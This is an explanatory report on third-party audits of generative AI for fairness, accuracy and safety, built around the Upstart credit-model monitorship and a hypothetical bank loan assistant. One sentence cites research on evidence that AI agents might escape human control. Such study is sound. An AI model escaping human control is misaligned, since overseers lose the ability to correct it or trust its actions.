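# Third-party auditing of general-purpose generative AI systems for fairness, accuracy and safety

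## What a third-party audit is and what makes a generative model different

An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against a stated claim or standard, ending in a reported finding. In a third-party audit, the auditor belongs to neither the company that makes the system nor the one that uses it. Accountants and product-testing laboratories have long worked this way. In *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) trace the newer practice of AI auditing to a 2014 article and note that many of the procedures developed since then suit only one sector, such as hiring, or one stage of development.

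Those procedures are poorly suited to general-purpose generative AI systems, which are chatbots and other products that produce text, code or images on request. People can ask them nearly anything, and the range of possible outputs is almost as wide. One company usually trains the model and many others adapt it, so it is harder to determine who is responsible for a failure. The same question can also produce a different answer when it is asked again.

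### How an audit differs from other testing

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives a general definition of an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and using it to determine how far an organisation fulfils a set of requirements. These requirements, called audit criteria, can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policies. ISO wrote the guide for management systems (the policies and processes by which an organisation runs itself), but it allows other uses if the auditors have the right competence. The main part that applies to AI is the order of work, in which criteria come first, then evidence, then a finding. Without criteria, an examiner may discover interesting facts but has no basis for a pass or a fail.

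A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. A benchmark score becomes evidence in an audit once someone has stated what score the claim requires and argued that the questions resemble the use at issue. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, recommends that evaluators set the range of acceptable results before they run the test. Otherwise, they can easily see a score of 82% and then decide that 80% was enough to pass.

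In a red-team exercise, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Bogen points out that people use the term for two different jobs. One is looking for harms that nobody foresaw, which calls for a broad mix of testers who are free to try whatever they like. The other is checking whether a particular safeguard holds, which calls for specialists and perhaps a protocol that lets them count how often it fails. A red team that finds a failure has proved that the failure can happen, but it usually has not measured how often. If the team finds nothing, that is weak evidence that no failures exist, because the result depends so much on who searched and for how long.

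A company can test its own system with the same techniques an outside auditor would use, often with better access. It can also test early enough to change the design, whereas *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) warns that problems an external audit finds after release may do harm before they are fixed. But the company has a conflict of interest because, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing*, it judges whether its system is too risky to release while competing on speed and market position.

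None of these terms has a settled definition. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" for all of these activities and reserve "audit" for the systematic kind that provides assurance. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for the examination of the technology and "assurance" for the technology and process together. Readers can therefore learn little from a report's label, and it is safer to look for the claim, the evidence and the finding.

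Even a genuine audit may be narrow in scope. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools on a specific bias metric. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) rates such audits highly for comparing organisations but poorly for discovering new forms of discrimination.

### Provider, deployer, auditor and regulator

Suppose a bank builds an assistant that reads each loan application and recommends whether staff should approve it, decline it or refer it to a specialist. The bank pays an AI company for access to the model behind the assistant. The AI company is the provider because it trains the model and serves it to others, and the bank is the deployer because it uses the provider's model in its own product or decisions.

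In ISO's terms, a first-party audit is a provider's test of its own model. A second-party audit is done by a customer with a stake in the result, such as a bank testing the model before signing a contract. A third-party audit is done by an independent body, such as a certification firm, a university group, a civil society organisation or a government agency. An audit by hired outsiders can still be first-party, because ISO counts work done on a company's behalf as internal. Bogen's criteria for independence are more useful here than who pays the auditor. They include who decides which systems the auditor sees, who chooses the questions, and who controls what becomes public.

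The regulator writes or enforces the rules that often serve as audit criteria. Brundage and colleagues note that governments typically do not conduct audits themselves and act mainly through standards and through enforcement after a violation. However, government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then addressed.

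Legal definitions divide the roles slightly differently. Under Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, "provider" also covers a firm that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. A software company that built the loan assistant on someone else's model and sold it to banks would therefore be a provider too. An auditor who tests compliance with the Act has to use the Act's definition.

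### How a language model produces an answer

A language model, the kind of generative model behind a chatbot, writes one word piece at a time. These pieces are called tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token by what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one. A setting called temperature controls how much the weights matter. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

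$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the bank's assistant receives an application and the next token it generates is its recommendation. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 60% for "approve", 30% for "decline" and 10% for "refer". An auditor who submits the identical application five times might get approve, approve, decline, approve and refer, even though the software hasn't changed. An auditor who asked only once would most likely record an approval. Even five requests can mislead, because the chance that all five return "approve" is $0.6^5$, or about 8%, and the chance that "decline" never appears is $0.7^5$, or about 17%. The auditor wants to know the 60/30/10 split, and each answer is one draw from it.

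The temperature setting changes how often the model gives each answer. With the same scores, a temperature of 0.5 gives roughly 78% approve, 20% decline and 2% refer, while a temperature of 2 gives 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the share of "approve" answers approaches 100%. So an auditor who tests at 0.5 when the bank runs the assistant at 1 will understate the rate of "decline" answers by a third, even if the auditor counts them correctly.

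Developers choose this randomness because varied output tends to read better and can even improve results on reasoning tasks. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes it from variation that arises in the system serving the model and persists at temperature zero. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers demonstrated the second kind by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an openly available model 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

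The main cause was variation in how busy the server was. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes the top-ranked token. When the researchers replaced the arithmetic with a version whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. Auditors who run a model on their own hardware can do the same, though the model will run more slowly. This isn't possible through a provider's service, where auditors also can't control other customers' traffic.

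Different wording need not mean a different answer, since both of Feynman's birthplaces are correct. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that when models reason at length before answering, tiny early differences can grow into different chains of reasoning and change the measured accuracy. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the effect on a token's probability was negligible near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, the range where a borderline loan decision would fall. For most audits at ordinary temperatures, deliberate sampling probably has a larger effect than these numerical differences.

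A credit-scoring tool, by contrast, takes a fixed list of inputs, such as income, debts and repayment history, applies a fixed rule and returns one number. The same application always gets the same score, so if an auditor changes one input, the difference in the score is exactly the effect of that input for that applicant. The auditor can also list every field the tool accepts. The bank's assistant takes free text of almost any kind and returns free text, so nobody can list its possible inputs, and someone has to judge how to classify each output before the auditor can count results.

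### The model and the system

Suppose the bank now adds one line to the text the model receives with every application, telling it to refer any file with a missing document. For an incomplete file, the probability of "refer" might rise from 10% to nearly 100%, even though the model itself has not changed.

Auditors therefore need separate words for the model and the system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews the definitions in academic papers, laws and standards and finds the boundary between the two ambiguous. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) and its architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface. For an audit, the system is the model as users meet it, with its instructions, tools, filters and settings. A tool that looks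 up the applicant's account history changes the text the model works from, and a filter may block an answer after the model has written it. The European Commission also treats AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks, as systems under the AI Act that typically contain a general-purpose model.

Courts and regulators have already had to distinguish between a model and the application built on it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the chat application AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court held them at fault, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added drew out the behaviour. In 2023, the Italian data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, then let it return after OpenAI added disclosures. However, the personal data at issue may already have been embedded in the model, where a change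 to the service could not remove it.

Auditing the model alone is therefore not enough to assess the bank's assistant, and the results of auditing the assistant would reveal little about other products that use the same model. Mökander and colleagues propose three kinds of audit: governance audits of the company that trains the model, model audits before release, and application audits of the products that others build with it. They argue that all three are necessary and need to be coordinated.

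Auditors may also not know which model they have tested. A user's software requests a model from a provider by sending a name, called an identifier. The same identifier may not always return the same model, and the software around the model changes too. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

### What fairness, accuracy and safety ask

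Fairness concerns how the system treats people of different groups, and it has several definitions. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable outcomes across groups. Counterfactual fairness, in its simplest form, requires that the outcome stay the same if only the person's group were changed. Mökander and colleagues point out that such definitions are often mutually exclusive. Suppose one group of the bank's applicants has lower incomes on average. An assistant that gives identical files identical recommendations will probably approve that group less often. The bank could equalise the rates only by treating some identical files differently. An auditor who has not picked a definition in advance can report either a pass or a fail from the same data.

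Accuracy means that the output is correct. For example, the assistant's summary should match the application, and the applicant should really have missed the two payments it mentions. Auditors need a reference answer to check this. One exists for the applicant's monthly income, but one may not exist at the time of the audit for whether the applicant is a good risk. Checking for consistency is not enough, because a system can give the same wrong figure five times out of five.

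Brundage and colleagues define safety as a system functioning without causing significant harm, by accident or through misuse. The bank's auditor might test whether the assistant recommends loans that would ruin the borrower, or whether it will help a fraudster forge payslips. The definition counts bias as a cause of accidents, so safety and fairness overlap, and an auditor has to decide whether to classify a biased refusal under safety or fairness. Safety can also conflict with usefulness, since an assistant that refused to answer anything would pass the payslip test but be useless to the bank.

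### Black-box and white-box access

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Brundage and colleagues say most current third-party evaluations work this way. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal activity. What they call gray-box access falls between the two, and might include the probabilities of the output tokens or the model's written reasoning.

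In the loan example, a black-box auditor has to estimate the 60/30/10 split by sending the same request many times. An auditor who can see token probabilities can read the split from a single request, at least when the recommendation is one token long. This works less well when the recommendation is a full paragraph, because many different texts can express the same recommendation. White-box access lets the auditor examine the computation behind an answer as well as the answer itself. This is one reason deeper access can support a higher assurance level, which is a grade for how much confidence an audit justifies.

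Audit access varies in which version of the model the auditor receives, as well as in how deeply they can examine it. Brundage and colleagues list access to the production version, which users interact with and which has every safeguard in place, and access to a version with few safeguards, which lets auditors measure what the model can do when it does not refuse. The weights do not contain the bank's instructions, filters or settings, so an auditor of the loan assistant needs to get those from the bank, however much access the provider gives.

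## What an audit of a credit model can establish

The audit of Upstart, which ran from December 2020 to March 2024, left one of the most detailed public records of any audit of a working credit model. Upstart is a US company whose software decides which applicants its partner banks should offer personal loans and at what interest rate. Its model uses machine learning, so it derives its rule from the records of past borrowers instead of using one written by hand. But like the credit-scoring tools described earlier, it works from a fixed list of inputs.

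The audit grew out of a dispute over education data. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a report concluding that lenders such as Upstart charged graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges more than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this but stopped grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores. It grouped them by graduates' incomes instead, with an adjustment so that colleges serving mainly one minority group averaged the same as the rest. Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, then agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm brought in machine-learning specialists and a statistician.

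### The agreement

The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) with Upstart and the Center required Upstart to pay up to $1.75 million for the monitor's work. The fee could not depend on the findings, and Upstart could not dismiss the monitor without good cause. The monitor chose the tests after hearing from all sides and had the final say over its reports. Upstart could withhold source code and similar secrets only if the monitor did not reasonably need them.

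Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time, and the two advocacy groups promised not to sue it under fair-lending law while the agreement lasted. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups were free to sue and could end the agreement, but they could not ask a court to make Upstart comply.

Upstart also got limits on publication, so the public reports could not state its specific results on any test. Readers can therefore learn that a ratio fell below a threshold but not what the ratio was, and nobody outside the agreement can recheck the arithmetic.

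Relman Colfax, the monitor, set out the law and the history in its first report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021). It published its test results under the same title in a second report (November 2021) and a third (September 2022), and ended the series with a fourth (March 2024).

### The decision and the data

Upstart's process has three stages. A machine-learning model predicts how likely each applicant is to default or to repay early. A pricing engine turns those predictions into an annual interest rate. An approval engine then makes an offer if the rate is within the maximum of at least one eligible partner bank, and declines the applicant otherwise.

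Relman Colfax tested only applicants who met at least one partner bank's minimum criteria, so that the results would reflect Upstart's model and not the banks' rules. It also gave every applicant the same loan amount and term, because differences in the loans requested might otherwise have caused a gap between groups.

Outside mortgages, US lenders usually don't know an applicant's race or sex, so Upstart supplied estimates. It estimated race from surname and neighbourhood, inferred sex from first names, and took age from dates of birth. Someone with a 50% probability of being Black and a 50% probability of being white counted as half a person in each group. The estimates for Native American and multiracial applicants were too unreliable to use, so the audit did not cover those groups. Any errors in the remaining estimates affect every comparison by race or sex.

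### Testing for variables that stand in for race, sex or age

US law generally bars lenders from using race or sex as an input to a credit model. It also bars close proxies, which Relman Colfax described as variables whose predictive value comes solely or largely from their correlation with a protected characteristic. Very local geography is a common example because American neighbourhoods are so segregated.

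Upstart's list of variables contained no protected characteristics, but some variables could have been proxies for them. To look for proxies, the analysts tried to predict each borrower's race from the model's inputs. If the predictions were much better than guesses based on each group's share of the population, some of the inputs might be proxies. The analysts used a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They scored both by F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. They later did the same for sex and age.

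| Characteristic predicted | Guessing from group shares | Linear model | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

Relman Colfax judged the gains for race and sex too small to matter. That is easier to accept for race than for sex, where the linear model gained 0.10. But the analysts also scored how well each variable alone predicted group membership, with 0.3 as the level for concern. No variable reached 0.1 for race or 0.3 for sex.

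Several variables, such as graduation year, did predict age. The analysts therefore retrained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on borrowers of 62 and over, with and without the suspect variables. Within either group, a variable can't improve accuracy by separating borrowers of 62 and over from younger ones. Removing the variables still made a small but statistically significant difference to accuracy in at least one group, so they were not working only as proxies for being 62 or over. The test did not measure how much of their predictive value came from age, which is the harder part of the legal definition. Relman Colfax recommended that Upstart treat all graduation years before a certain point as the same, and Upstart agreed.

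Relman Colfax concluded that it could not rule out proxies that the model forms internally by combining variables. Suppose that length of credit history and type of degree each reveal almost nothing about race, but that a long history together with a particular degree is common in one group and rare in the others. A machine-learning model can find that combination and use it as if it were a new variable. A random forest can also combine inputs, and it still predicted race poorly, which is some reassurance, but its combinations need not match those in Upstart's model. Relman Colfax suggested that Upstart keep weighing the benefits of its model against those of a more interpretable one.

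### Comparing approvals and prices

A model with no proxies can still approve one group much less often than another. The usual measure is the adverse impact ratio, which divides a group's rate of favourable outcomes by that of the reference group. If a lender approves 45% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, then

$$\text{adverse impact ratio} = \frac{45\%}{60\%} = 0.75$$

The ratio of 0.75 is below the customary threshold of 0.80, which comes from a rule of thumb that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission developed for hiring. A ratio this low warrants investigation but does not prove a violation. The doctrine of disparate impact covers practices that are neutral on their face but disadvantage a protected group. Applying it involves three questions, and the ratio is evidence only on the first, which is whether the model disadvantages such a group. The other two are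 whether the model serves a legitimate business need and whether a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need.

The gap also has to be larger than chance would easily produce. With 200 applicants in each group, the difference between 45% and 60% is about three standard deviations, well above the two that Relman Colfax required. With 40 in each group, the ratio is still 0.75, but the difference is only about 1.3 standard deviations.

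Relman Colfax set its threshold at 0.90. Approval rates of 52% and 60% would prompt a search for alternatives at that level, but not at 0.80. The firm said it was stricter than the hiring rule because many lenders already use 0.90 internally, and because analysts can change an automated credit model, rerun it and measure the effect, which is much harder to do with a hiring test.

A threshold can also help disadvantaged groups. Suppose an alternative model would raise the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lower the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. An auditor who forbade any deterioration would have to reject it, but one who used a threshold of 0.90 could accept it, because the ratio for women would remain well above 0.90.

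Interest rates have no favourable outcome to count, so the analysts divided the difference between two groups' average rates by the standard deviation of rates across all applicants. They treated anything above 0.30 as large enough to matter. If one group paid 22% on average and the other 20%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the result would be 0.25, too small to trigger a search.

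The analysts made these comparisons without adjusting for creditworthiness, which looks unfair to the lender because groups may differ in their real risk of default. Relman Colfax argued that adjusting at this stage would assume the answer to a later question, which is whether another credit score might predict default equally well with a smaller gap between groups. An auditor who compared only applicants with equal scores would be taking the existing score for granted.

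In the first quarter of 2021, Black applicants and women had lower approval rates than their reference groups, but the ratio of approval rates was below 0.90 only for Black applicants. Hispanic applicants, Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and people aged 62 and over had higher approval rates than their reference groups. In Upstart's figures for the first quarter of 2022, the ratio was again below 0.90 only for Black applicants, though Hispanic applicants now also had a lower approval rate than their reference group. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced somewhat higher interest rates in the 2021 data, but the differences were all below the 0.30 threshold.

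Public statements oversimplified that last finding. The monitor had found pricing disparities and judged them too small to pursue, but in the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* (2024), a joint press release, an Upstart executive said the monitor had confirmed that the model "does not lead to pricing disparities". Upstart described the approval gap as an industry-wide challenge with roots in decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Relman Colfax partly agreed, noting that in its experience credit models often show such a gap for at least one group.

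### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is a model of similar accuracy with smaller gaps between groups. To find one, the analysts built a copy of Upstart's model and used optimisation software to try many combinations of its input variables. For each combination, they retuned and retrained the model, then measured its accuracy and group gaps. They ruled out any candidate that would create a meaningful new gap for another group or significantly worsen an existing one.

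Relman Colfax also had to decide how much accuracy an alternative model could lose. Upstart measured accuracy by a confidential error score, where lower is better. It split its borrower records into parts, trained the model on all but one, measured the error on the part left out, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The score was the average of the results. Using five parts, Relman Colfax calculated that this average had a standard error of 10 points, so there was about a 68% chance that a fresh set of similar data would give an average within 10 points of it. The firm treated an alternative as viable if its average error fell within that range. Because the average is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether a 10-point loss is large or small.

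Two candidates stood out in the third report:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error compared with the existing model | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group |
| Loan offers accepted | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, so an alternative model counts as wrong whenever it disagrees with the existing one about a borrower. But the existing model predicted more defaults than occurred. When the analysts compared only default predictions, leaving out early repayment, Model 2 did as well as the existing model. Model 4 missed more of the borrowers who defaulted but wrongly flagged fewer of those who repaid.

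Relman Colfax, the monitor, would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart changed its model before the analyses were finished. The monitor did not want to recommend a version of an outdated model, so it recommended that Upstart apply the same method to its current and future models. It did not assess whether Model 2 would have predicted risk less accurately for some groups than for others, although that check was one of its conditions for recommending a model.

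### Must an alternative match the measured accuracy?

Upstart accepted nearly everything else, including the 0.90 threshold, but rejected the 10-point allowance. It wanted to compare the two models directly on the same parts of the data and to measure the uncertainty in the difference between them.

An invented example shows why the methods disagree. Suppose the existing model's errors on five parts of the data are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and the alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. The averages are 500 and 505. The monitor's method treats the alternative as viable because the difference between the averages is smaller than the standard error of the first, which is about 7 points. Upstart's method treats it as clearly less accurate because its error is higher by the same amount on every part.

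Upstart argued that the monitor's method was statistically unsound and would unacceptably reduce its model's accuracy. It also said it had less room for error than an ordinary bank, because it depends on capital from lenders and investors who choose it for its predictions. The estimated 3.6% fall in expected profit under Model 2 gives that argument some support, although the estimate rests on a doubtful assumption.

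Relman Colfax replied that a real difference in a score may still be too small to matter. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline on borrowers from the training period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. The firm interpreted this result cautiously, partly because the analysts had used the later data when choosing which variables to remove. It also cited lenders that accept a fixed loss, such as a 5% drop in an accuracy measure, before they consider a model worth rebuilding. Because developers optimise the existing model for its accuracy score, an alternative will often score a little worse. A lender that insists on equal accuracy would rarely if ever adopt one, and its testing could become "window-dressing", in the words of the fourth report.

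Upstart's comparison is the better way to tell whether one model is less accurate than another. But it doesn't settle how much accuracy a lender should give up to narrow a gap, and the monitor's allowance is a poor way to decide that. With 15 parts instead of five, the allowance would have shrunk from 10 points to about 5, even though nothing about Upstart's business would have changed. A tolerance set in advance, based on what the lender already accepts elsewhere, would be easier to defend. Upstart itself usually ignored improvements of less than one point as too small to justify an update, which suggests some tolerance, though much less than 10 points.

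Relman Colfax acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart, and knew of no case that had decided a comparable question. Upstart said its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but Relman Colfax did not verify this. The monitorship ended with the two sides at an impasse.

### What made the audit possible

Upstart's process ends in either an offer at a stated interest rate or a refusal, so an auditor can count the outcomes without interpreting them. Upstart also has a record of everyone who applied, so an approval rate for early 2021 describes a real population. But as Relman Colfax warned, equal approval rates among applicants are little comfort if a lender's marketing has already screened out disadvantaged people.

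The analysts could also rerun the model without it changing between tests. They put the same 100,000 applicants through the existing model and each alternative, using the same pricing engine, so any difference in approvals came from the choice of model. Because they had their own copy, they could finish analysing the old version after Upstart had moved to a newer one. This access took considerable work, and protecting Upstart's confidential information made the testing much slower than a company's own internal testing would be.

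Finally, auditors can check the model's predictions against whether borrowers later repay or default, but only for loans that were made. If the model wrongly refuses 100 people who would have repaid, the mistakes are never recorded, and later models learn from data in which those people are missing. An audit can therefore establish how accurately a credit model ranks the people it approved, but auditors must largely infer its errors about the people it refused.

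### US rules in 2026

In April 2026, federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers other AI models, including those a bank buys from a vendor. The guidance would therefore apply to a bank's use of a model like Upstart's but not to the loan assistant described earlier, even if both made the same decisions. Regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for the excluded tools.

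The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Another national bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. Relman Colfax had cited the 1997 guidance to support replacing a variable with a less discriminatory one that is comparably predictive. The agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

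A larger change came in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. Since 1977 the regulation had recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its results. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in a final rule effective July 21, 2026, arguing that the Act's wording does not support it. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from NCLC, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the change, sets out the old and new text.

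Under the new rule, an adverse impact ratio of 0.75 does not indicate a violation of Regulation B, even if the lender rejected an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. Proxies remain unlawful only if someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage a group. The tests on Upstart's variables measured correlation, so an auditor would now need separate evidence of intent.

Other laws still cover unintended discriminatory effects. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and loans to improve or maintain a home. The federal housing department has proposed repealing its regulation on such claims, but NCLC maintains that they remain available under the Act. State law may apply to other loans. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong statutes, and New York's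 financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there.

The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in federal court in Washington to overturn the rule, with Relman Colfax among its lawyers. When NCLC described the case shortly before the rule's effective date, it was still pending and the plaintiffs had not asked the court to suspend the rule. Courts can also reject the Bureau's reading of the Act in other cases. An auditor of a lender that operates nationally therefore has to state which law the audit criteria come from, since the same approval gap may have no consequence under Regulation B but still support a claim in New York.

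## Which conclusions carry over to a generative model

Relman Colfax tested specific claims about Upstart's model, such as whether Black applicants' approval rate was at least 90% of white applicants' rate, rather than whether the model was fair in general. Before running any tests, an auditor of a generative model also has to break the question "is it fair, accurate and safe?" into specific claims. The evidence will usually support fewer of these claims than it did in the Upstart audit.

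The credit audit relied on a known set of applicants, countable outcomes, a fixed copy of the model and later repayment records. The model also had a single task, so an auditor could ask whether an alternative performed it equally well.

A public chatbot meets almost none of these conditions. Nobody has a list of the people who will use it or the questions they will ask, and its answers do not divide neatly into favourable and unfavourable. The provider may change the model between two tests, and for most answers no later event, such as a missed payment, shows whether the answer was good. There may also be no standard to apply. *Auditing large language models* (2023) points out that a model used in many sectors does not fit the rules of any one of them.

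Most of these problems come from open-ended use of the model rather than from the model itself. A bank that restricts how the model is used can therefore regain many of the credit audit's advantages.

### Turning a question into a claim

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) argues that many evaluations are weak because they go straight from a vague concept to a test. For example, researchers might ask people to label outputs as stereotyping or not without first defining stereotyping. It also suggests stating what an evaluation measures as the amount of a concept in a population of instances. For a loan assistant's accuracy, that might be the percentage of summaries that misstate a missed payment, among summaries of all the applications the bank received in March.

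The wording matters because people tend to claim more than they measured. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) criticises claims of general reasoning ability based on exam questions. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on the same work, gives the example of inferring expert-level mathematical reasoning from success on olympiad problems.

An auditor can check a summary against the loan file, but some safety claims have no comparable record to check against. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies Salaudeen and colleagues' framework to evidence that AI agents might escape human control. It leaves out the framework's check of whether a test agrees with an established measure, because none exists for the concepts involved.

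### Five kinds of claim

The easiest claim to prove is that a failure exists. If the assistant tells a customer even once to leave a debt off an application, then it can give such advice, however many good answers it also gives. The auditor needs the exact input and output, the settings, the date, and a reason for counting the output as a failure. The company may not be able to reproduce the failure on the first try, because the model samples its answers. Failed attempts help show how often the failure happens, but they don't disprove that it happened.

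To claim a failure rate, an auditor needs a test distribution, a rule for drawing cases from it, a reliable grader and enough cases to keep chance error small. Suppose an auditor draws 600 of March's applications at random and finds that 12 of their summaries contain a wrong figure. The estimated error rate is 2%, but this estimate holds only for applications like those in March.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains this limit with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far supports the claim that emeralds are green, but it equally supports the claim that they are "grue", meaning green if someone examines them before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The two claims differ only about emeralds that nobody has examined yet. Likewise, if all of March's applications were typed, the 588 correct summaries fit both "the assistant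 usually reads loan files correctly" and "the assistant usually reads typed loan files correctly". Testing another 600 typed files would not help distinguish these claims, but testing a few dozen handwritten ones might.

To claim that two groups or two versions differ, an auditor must test both under the same conditions, with a measure that works equally well for both. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a measure valid in one condition may not be equivalent in another. If a grader is stricter with Spanish letters than with English ones, the auditor may report a gap that exists only in the grading. However, the auditor can show that a new version makes more errors than the old one on a set of questions without knowing either version's error rate in real use.

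The evidence that a company followed a stated process comes from its records and staff. If a provider says it tests every new version on 500 loan questions before release, the auditor can compare the test logs with the release dates and ask who had the authority to stop a release. But this would not show that the questions were any good.

The most ambitious claim is that a certain kind of failure will never occur in any use. One example is enough to disprove this, but no finite test can prove it, because the failure may lie among the inputs that nobody tried. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ possible messages of just ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but a tester who had tried a billion per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than one in $10^{23}$. Even an input that passed may fail next time.

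Testing cannot prove such a claim. If ordinary software discards every output except "approve", "decline" and "refer", a programmer can prove from the code that the bank's system never returns anything else. This proof cannot show that the system never approves a ruinous loan. Companies sometimes claim more than they can prove from a system's design. Reynolds describes companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because of how they had built them. Researchers later measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

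### One model in three uses

Suppose the bank uses the same model to score loan files, to draft letters to applicants and to advise the public about loans.

For scoring, the bank gives the model a form with fixed fields and accepts only a number and one of the three recommendations. Most of the credit audit's methods still work here. The bank knows who applied, and the auditor can calculate adverse impact ratios after running each file several times to allow for randomness.

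Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, show that auditors can measure a group gap in a model's scores with only black-box access. In one test, the commercial model GPT-4.1-mini scored biographies by profession, and the researchers estimated how much better its scores ranked people in one group than in another. They trained stand-in models that matched the answers collected so far but implied the largest and smallest plausible gaps, then queried GPT-4.1-mini on the biographies where the stand-ins disagreed most. This method needed about 340 queries to bring the average error below 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 1,750 for stratified sampling. However, it requires correct answers and group membership for the test cases, and a lender has no correct answers for the people it refused.

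The search for a less discriminatory alternative is harder to repeat with a generative model. Relman Colfax retrained its copy of Upstart's model from scratch. The bank usually can't do that with the provider's model, though it can drop a field from its form or reword its instructions.

When the model writes letters, the bank still has a record of everyone it wrote to, but the output is now a page of text. The auditor can count factual errors, such as a reason for refusal that doesn't match the file. But to compare groups, the auditor has to define an outcome to measure, such as whether a refusal letter explains how to appeal. If 90% of men's letters and 72% of women's do, the ratio is 0.80. Another auditor might measure politeness or reading level instead and find no gap in the same letters.

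When the model advises the public, there is no list of cases either. The bank doesn't know the race, sex or finances of most people who ask, and the right answer may depend on something they left out, such as another loan. If the advice is bad, the customer may borrow elsewhere and the bank will never find out. The auditor can write test questions, or sample real ones if the bank shares its logs, but next month's customers may ask about something else.

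These invented findings show how the claims weaken:

| Use | Finding about errors | Finding about groups |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring loan files | The recommendation broke the bank's lending rules for 2% of March's applicants | Black applicants' approval rate in March was 0.85 times white applicants' rate |
| Drafting letters | 3% of March's refusal letters gave a reason that did not match the file | Women's refusal letters explained how to appeal 0.80 times as often as men's |
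| Advising the public | The assistant answered 6% of the auditor's 500 questions wrongly | Changing the customer's name changed the advice on 4% of those questions |

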